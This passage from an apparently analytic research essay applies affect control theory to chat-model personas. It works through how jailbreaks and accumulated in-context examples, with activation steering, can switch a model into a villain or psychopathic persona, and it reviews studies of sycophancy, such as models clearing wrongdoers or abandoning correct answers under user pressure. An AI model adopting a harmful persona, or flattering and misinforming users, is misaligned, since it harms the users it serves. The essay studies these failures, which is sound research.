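| Villain (−2.0) | Harmful | −1.96 | 0.00 |
| Villain (−2.0) | Protective | −0.48 | 2.31 |

The harmful act would badly damage the assistant's identity, but it confirms the villain's almost perfectly, so refusing would cause deflection for the villain. The villain's crime still produces some deflection, because harming an ordinary person also disturbs the impressions of the victim and the act, but the part that concerns the villain's own goodness disappears.

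The new character doesn't have to be very wicked. If the persona can choose only between these two acts, the harmful one fits better once the persona's evaluation drops below about −0.63. A model that half adopts a villain, with an evaluation of −0.1, midway between its original character and the villain, would still choose the protective act. A small further change in the reference could flip the choice.

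The calculation is consistent with the high success rates of the jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues tried, but the rates could also be high because the models were simply following instructions. Praising the new villain for being gentle, as in the earlier test, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Preferring the identity already assigned

The calculation also assumes that a model treats an assigned identity as a standard worth keeping. *The Artificial Self* (2026) tested something close to this by giving each model an identity in its system prompt, showing it several alternatives and asking how much it would like to switch to each. Some prompts identified the model with its weights, the numbers set during training, and others with its character. The models consistently disliked a control that mixed contradictory statements into the weights identity. One proposed explanation is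 that a coherent character is a better guide to what text should come next.

There was only one incoherent identity, though, and the models saw it beside its coherent version, which may have made the contradictions stand out. A follow-up experiment used coherent and incoherent versions of six identities and never showed both versions of an identity together. Across 4,200 trials with five models, each coherent version still had a higher average rating than its incoherent counterpart.

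But models rated an incoherent identity much higher when it was their own. The incoherent identity in the system prompt received the highest average rating of all the options in 36 of 48 set-ups, and the second highest in the other 12. This was largely because GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 preferred their current identity in every set-up. Grok often gave the reason that the identity matched its system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes set them aside or argued that they reflected real uncertainty.

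So an identity can be stable for whoever holds it even when others find it unattractive, which is roughly how Heise's theory treats a bad identity. The resemblance is limited, because EPA ratings do not measure logical coherence and nobody challenged these identities in conversation. A model that says it wants to keep an identity may still drop it when a user applies pressure.

### Evidence that adds up to a switch

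A prompt can also change a persona gradually, by supplying examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats the model as if it held a belief about which of two concepts applies, such as a psychopathic persona or its usual one. Each example in the prompt counts as evidence. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity, changes the belief the model starts with.

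Their equation for the belief is

log odds of the persona = b + am + γNᵏ

The odds are the probability of the persona divided by the probability of its alternative. The constant b is the starting belief, which is strongly negative for a persona that post-training has suppressed. N is the number of examples, and γ is how much they count. The strength of the steering is m, and a measures its effect. Because the exponent k is below 1, each new example adds less than the one before.

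The table uses invented values: b = −6, γ = 1, k = 0.5, and steering that adds or subtracts 2.

| Examples in the prompt | No steering | Steering towards the persona | Steering away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 27% | 73% | 4.7% |
| 49 | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| 81 | 95% | 99% | 73% |

The first nine examples hardly change the behaviour, although they have moved the log odds halfway to the switch. The persona then takes over within a few dozen examples. The switch comes when the log odds reach zero, at

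N* = [−(b + am)/γ]^(1/k)

In this case, 36 examples are needed without steering, 16 with steering towards the persona and 64 with steering away from it. Modest steering towards the persona can therefore more than halve the number needed.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements. The persona would answer "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, so a model could not match it by always agreeing. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would.

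The equation predicted the model's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. Predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.97. Similar patterns appeared in two other small models, and in a task without personas where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news.

The close fit holds for average answers, for a choice between two concepts, and for moderate steering. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4 mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues did not test larger models or a direct instruction to be someone else. If their account extends to instructions, one sentence that assigns a character might have as much effect as dozens of examples.

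### The same sum in BayesACT

BayesACT's update takes a similar form when there are only two possible identities. An identity loses probability in proportion to e^(−D/α), so an event changes the log odds by the difference in deflection:

new log odds = old log odds + (D for the assistant − D for the villain)/α

In the harmful-act example, the difference in the persona's own evaluation is 6.93. With α at its default of 1, one harmful reply multiplies the odds of "villain" by about 1,000. An observer who was 99.9 percent sure it was dealing with an assistant would then consider "assistant" and "villain" about equally likely.

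Both equations add evidence to a starting belief, and in both, evidence that accumulates steadily can produce a sudden change of identity. Steering corresponds to changing the initial distribution over identities. The equations differ in what counts as evidence. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, it is how well the examples match the concept, whether that concept is psychopathy or a scrambled set of labels. BayesACT takes its evidence from deflection, so it could not distinguish two characters with the same EPA profile. Also, the hundredth example in the invented case above adds only a twentieth as much evidence as the first, whereas BayesACT gives a repeated event full weight as long as it causes the same deflection.

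The larger difference is that a BayesACT agent also acts. Under BayesACT, an assistant that has just been cruel should next be unusually kind, like the professor after yelling. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, every cruel answer in the prompt instead makes the next one more likely.

Their results therefore seem to count against the control principle, but the test could hardly have detected compensation even if it existed. Without examples, the model almost never gave the persona's answer, so that rate could hardly fall. The model also could not answer "no" more kindly than usual. A fairer test would let the model write freely after one or two out-of-character replies and have people rate its next act.

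### Whose reference it is

Marks and colleagues give the evidence a different role in their persona selection model, in which training changes the language model's picture of its character. They use this idea to explain several odd results. For example, when researchers trained a model to write insecure code unprompted, it also began to express a wish to harm people. This broad change did not occur when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Their explanation is that a programmer who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is only following instructions.

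They compare this to praising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. If the same logic holds within a conversation, a villain's speech requested by the user would be weak evidence about the Assistant, and the Assistant should come back when the scene ends. Affect control theory would predict that a persona that had really relabelled itself would defend the new identity.

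How far the villain replaces the Assistant depends on what kind of model produces the persona. If the model is only a neutral simulator (the "operating system" view), a full change of character would leave nothing of the old reference. If it has alien aims of its own (the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster), those aims would survive the change.

Marks and colleagues also consider an actor, another human-like persona that plays the Assistant and may distort the performance to suit itself. Such an actor could keep its own reference while playing a villain. Alternatively, post-training may have created a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses personas, perhaps by picking whichever one keeps the user engaged. The persona could then change for reasons unrelated to deflection.

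One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can persist when the model isn't writing as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin, and the model had to continue the message. One result would give the Assistant a task it liked, and the other a harmful task it disliked. In one version, the model gave the welcome result 88 percent of the time and the unwelcome one 1 percent. The bias appeared across 50 variants, while the same model before post-training typically gave each result about half the time. A jailbreak may therefore leave some of the Assistant's aversions in place while the model writes as the villain. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle which view is right.

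Critics object that the persona selection model explains results too easily after the fact, and they want its supporters to make surprising predictions in advance. If training on insecure code had left a language model harmless, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. Defenders reply that the code in those experiments looked deliberately sabotaged. They also point to a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. It is hard to see how supporters could have used the persona account to predict the opposite.

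Others accept the account for today's models but doubt it will last. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, might gradually distort the Assistant into something that resembles no character in the training text. Marks and colleagues consider this possible, though they had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. According to *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, the effects of three alignment techniques also depend on how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. A theory of how personas defend themselves can explain no more of that behaviour than the persona does.

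## Criticism, flattery and giving way to the user

Users can unsettle a persona without offering it another role, by telling the model that a correct answer is wrong, praising it lavishly, or asking it to approve of something they shouldn't have done. Affect control theory predicts different responses depending on how powerful the persona is supposed to be, so a model that gives way may still be keeping its identity.

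### Apologise, explain or insist

Suppose a user asks when a treaty came into force, gets the right year, and replies that the answer is wrong and careless. The model could apologise and change the year, explain the basis for its answer, or bluntly repeat it.

Criticism tends to make its target seem weaker. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* gives the example of a doctor whose potency drops from its usual 3.0 to −0.1 when another doctor talks down to them. The doctor reacts with exasperation or indignation.

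The calculation below uses invented numbers and covers only the persona's evaluation and potency. The criticism lowers evaluation by 1.0 and potency by 0.5. The persona's reply then moves each rating halfway to the reply's own. (Heise's equation for evaluation also gives the actor and the act nearly equal weight.) An apology has an evaluation and potency of (2.0, −0.5), an explanation (1.5, 1.5) and insisting (−0.5, 2.5).

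For an expert with a profile of (1.5, 2.5), the criticism leaves an impression of (0.5, 2.0). An apology changes this to (1.25, 0.75), so the remaining deflection is 0.25² + 1.75² = 3.13. The same steps give the other figures:

| Persona | Apologise | Explain | Insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (1.5, 2.5) | 3.13 | 0.81 | 2.31 |
| Assistant (1.5, 0.0) | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3.25 |
| Harsh critic (−0.5, 2.5) | 3.63 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

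The expert's best response is to explain, much like the corrected boss in Robinson and colleagues' example, whose best responses include instructing and counselling. The assistant is just as nice as the expert but has no lost power to regain, so its best response is to apologise, while the harsh critic should insist.

The calculation gives the same result whether or not the year was right. Mostafavi and colleagues describe a more ordinary apology, in which a grandmother and grandchild have fought and one of them apologises to restore the relationship. That apology makes up for something the person did. The model's apology lowers the assistant's deflection even though the model has done nothing wrong.

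Mostafavi and Porter simulated a longer dispute between a customer and a chatbot about a late order. Deflection rose when the customer complained or argued and fell when the bot offered first the shipping cost and then a full refund. By this measure, each concession improved the conversation, whether or not the customer was entitled to the money.

### Failure or faithful upkeep

An expert that apologises for a correct answer has failed to keep its identity, but the same apology may fit an assistant's identity perfectly. With the values above and an evaluation of 1.5, apologising becomes the best reply once the persona's potency is below about 0.19.

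Participants surveyed by Shank and colleagues rated "a virtual assistant" well above that level, at 1.80 for evaluation and 1.60 for potency. For this profile, explaining leaves a deflection of 0.51 and apologising leaves 1.85, so giving way would be a failure. But the participants rated a phrase, and a particular chat model's persona could be much meeker than the phrase suggests.

Researchers have to judge how deferential a model's persona is from ratings of its replies to neutral questions. If they inferred deference from the model's apologies and then concluded that the apologies uphold the persona, the argument would be circular. The ratings also have to be fairly precise, because an error of a few tenths in potency could change which reply the theory predicts.

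Another check would be to treat the persona as more powerful than usual. Suppose a user tells the assistant that it is in charge and that they will do whatever it decides, which raises the impression of its potency from 0.0 to 1.0. To return that impression to 0.0 in one step, the assistant needs a reply with a potency of −1.0, which is more deferential than its usual manner. It might ask what the user wants and leave the decision to them, whereas a model that simply goes along with users would accept the authority.

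### Praise, and approval for bad conduct

An expert persona should not answer flattery with flattery. Robinson and colleagues give the example of an expert who flatters a novice, which fails to maintain the expert's identity, and say that instructing would confirm it. The theory therefore suggests that an expert who is praised should return to the subject.

The prediction is less reassuring when a user seeks approval for bad conduct. The equation for the actor's evaluation can be applied to a kind adviser, rated 1.5, who either approves of the user (an act rated 2.0) or rebukes them (−1.0). The other values match those in the villain example, except that the user may be a wrongdoer, rated −1.5.

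| Adviser's reply | Adviser's evaluation afterwards |
|---|---|
| Approves of a decent person | 1.48 |
| Approves of a wrongdoer | 0.73 |
| Rebukes a wrongdoer | 0.13 |

Approving of a wrongdoer damages the adviser's standing, but rebuking one damages it more. The adviser can avoid nearly all the damage by deciding that the user is a decent person who did nothing wrong. Based on this rating alone, affect control theory predicts that a kind persona will make excuses for people. The calculation leaves out whoever the user hurt, which is a serious omission when the question is whether the user behaved badly.

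Chat models often excuse users. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, defined as excessive protection of users' desired self-image. When models judged people whom a Reddit community had found to be in the wrong, they cleared 42 percent of them on average, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 percent. Another test retells a dispute from the other party's side. A model that clears whoever is telling the story will clear both parties and so contradict itself.

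Praise and agreement can also have different effects on users. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Each chatbot either complimented the user or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted the user's opinion or kept a balanced view. Adopting the user's opinion reduced trust when the chatbot was complimentary but increased it when the tone was neutral. EPA ratings capture tone better than opinions, so they could miss agreement in a neutral tone, the kind of sycophancy that increased trust in this experiment.

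### Five turns of disagreement

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models hold a position under pressure. Its benchmark, SYCON Bench, contains 500 five-turn conversations. In some, the researchers assigned the model a side in a debate, and the user kept replying, "I do not agree with your argument", without giving a reason, which is close to pure criticism. In the others, the user defended a stereotype or a false belief with personal experience, claims about evidence and other kinds of persuasion.

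The table shows roughly how many turns some of the 17 models lasted before GPT-4o judged that they had given way. The maximum is five.

| Model | Debate | Stereotype | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 2.36 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 2.73 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
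| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

In debates, GPT-4o defended its assigned side almost to the end, but it usually stopped challenging a stereotype after the opening turns. This may be because the debate instructions gave it a clear position to maintain. But the users' arguments were also more persuasive in the stereotype conversations, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

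The weakest debater, Qwen2.5 7B, changed sides an average of 2.63 times in five turns. This is hard to reconcile with either reading of giving way, since both a deferential persona and an expert that has taken on a humbler identity should change sides once and then keep the new position. Repeated switching looks more like a model without a settled position, although some of the switches may be errors by the judge.

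Hong and colleagues also told models to reason in the third person as someone called Andrew. Nine of eleven models held out longer in debates with this prompt than with a second-person prompt that encouraged independent thinking. Qwen2.5 7B held out for 4.02 turns instead of 1.10. But when the user held a false belief, nine of the eleven gave way sooner with the Andrew prompt. A stronger identity should have helped in both settings, so the prompt probably changed something more specific to debating.

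Newer models still give way to pressure from users. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often such pressure swayed the reasoning of five models that process images as well as text. Mistral Small 4 was the most susceptible, at 61 percent with one round of pressure and 57 percent over several turns. Grok 4.2 Reasoning's rate fell from 37 percent with one round to 11 percent over several turns, but the rates of the other three models did not fall.

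The kind of pressure also mattered. With one round, models gave wrong answers 58 percent of the time on average in the "Statement" condition, 45 percent in "Authority" and 40 percent in "Social". If models gave way mainly out of deference to powerful people, one would expect the appeal to authority to work best.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently had the lowest sycophancy scores, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Conflicts in users' personal lives drew more sycophantic replies than conflicts at work.

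Such rankings are fragile because small details of a test can change which model looks more sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audited SycEval, a widely used test in which a user disputes the model's answer, and found that naming a particular alternative answer, and even the position of a formatting instruction, changed how often models gave way. All the models in the audit still gave way at every strength of rebuttal, so the behaviour itself is not in doubt.

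Tests also have to allow for users who are right. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) treats a model as sycophantic if it responds to pressure or fails to respond to evidence. It expresses independence from pressure as

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

Here π gives the probability of each possible reply, Q is the question, C is the evidence in the conversation, and P is the pressure, such as a claim of authority, with ∅ meaning no pressure. The condition holds if pressure does not change these probabilities.

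Taken literally, this condition would also count compensation as sycophancy. A stern judge that becomes sterner after flattery has changed its reply because of pressure, but in the opposite direction to the one the flatterer wanted. To test affect control theory, a researcher would have to apply the condition to the judge's ruling and measure the judge's manner separately.

### Agreement and the assigned persona

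If giving way can help maintain an identity, the same model should agree more when it plays an agreeable character than when it plays a disagreeable one. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested this in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) with 13 small open-weight models and 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model filled in a questionnaire about how agreeable each character was. It then played the character in response to prompts, 4,950 in all, in which users stated opinions and asked for agreement.

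In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 for OLMo 3 7B. The largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the reverse (−0.48), and one very small model agreed with everything whatever character it played. (The paper's abstract mentions an effect of 2.33 standard deviations, but the largest in its results is 1.28.)

In the same nine models, the default assistant agreed more than the average character did:

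| Model | Agreement as the default assistant | Average agreement across personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit persona anchors the model. Alternatively, the default assistant may be more deferential than most of the characters.

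These results fit identity upkeep, but they are weak evidence for a control loop. A model told to play a confrontational critic will disagree because the prompt describes someone who disagrees. Shah and colleagues didn't challenge the personas and then measure their recovery. They also identified agreement by matching keywords, which may work less well for characters who speak unusually. And agreeableness is closer to evaluation than to potency, while the expert and the assistant in the worked example differ only in potency.

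### Training on approval

The main rival explanation is that models could learn to agree with users through preference training, whatever persona they have. In this training, a model learns from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other, and people may tend to prefer flattering replies. *ELEPHANT* found that datasets used for preference training reward socially sycophantic replies.

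Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested when in training sycophancy appears, using three small models whose developers had released copies from each stage. Instruction tuning teaches the base model to imitate sample replies, and preference training follows. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through a last stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

The researchers used three tests: SycEval, an opinion test and *ELEPHANT*. In SycEval, a user disputes correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly strong rebuttals, and the score is the percentage of those answers that become wrong. The opinion test measures agreement with users' stated views, and 50 percent is neutral.

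| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
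| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| *ELEPHANT* | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Most of the rise in social sycophancy came with instruction tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from the stage that rewards verifiable answers, which has no obvious connection with pleasing people.

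Approval could still have an indirect influence, because much of the instruction data was written by other companies' models that had already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. They also found that the preferred replies in the preference data were, on average, more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. So the data rewards sycophancy, even though training on it often did not make the models more sycophantic.

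Hong and colleagues concluded instead that alignment training amplifies sycophancy, but their results are mixed. The chat version of a model gave way to a stereotype sooner than the base version in five of six comparisons, but it resisted a false belief for longer in four of six. They compared only base and chat versions, so they could not separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

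Approval training and identity maintenance are also compatible explanations. Training could make the default Assistant deferential, and the Assistant could then behave in keeping with that identity. Affect control theory conflicts with the claim that training makes a model tend to agree whatever character it plays. Shah and colleagues' results count against that claim for nine of their models, at least when nobody is pressuring the character.

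A better test would be to praise a harsh persona, such as a villain. If the model simply tends to agree with users, praise should soften the persona, whereas affect control theory predicts that the persona will be harsher than after a neutral message.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) already has much of the necessary design. It contains about 950 situations in which someone pressures the model to agree, using flattery and seven other methods. Each situation appears with three system prompts that assign a personality and one that is neutral, so only the persona differs. A researcher could add a harsh critic and a version of each situation without the flattery.

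Running this test on SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 at each stage of training would address both explanations. Both models agreed more when playing more agreeable characters, and copies from before and after preference training are available. If flattery softens the critic only after preference training, approval is the likelier cause. If the critic already responds more harshly to flattery than to a neutral message before preference training, that training can't have created the response.
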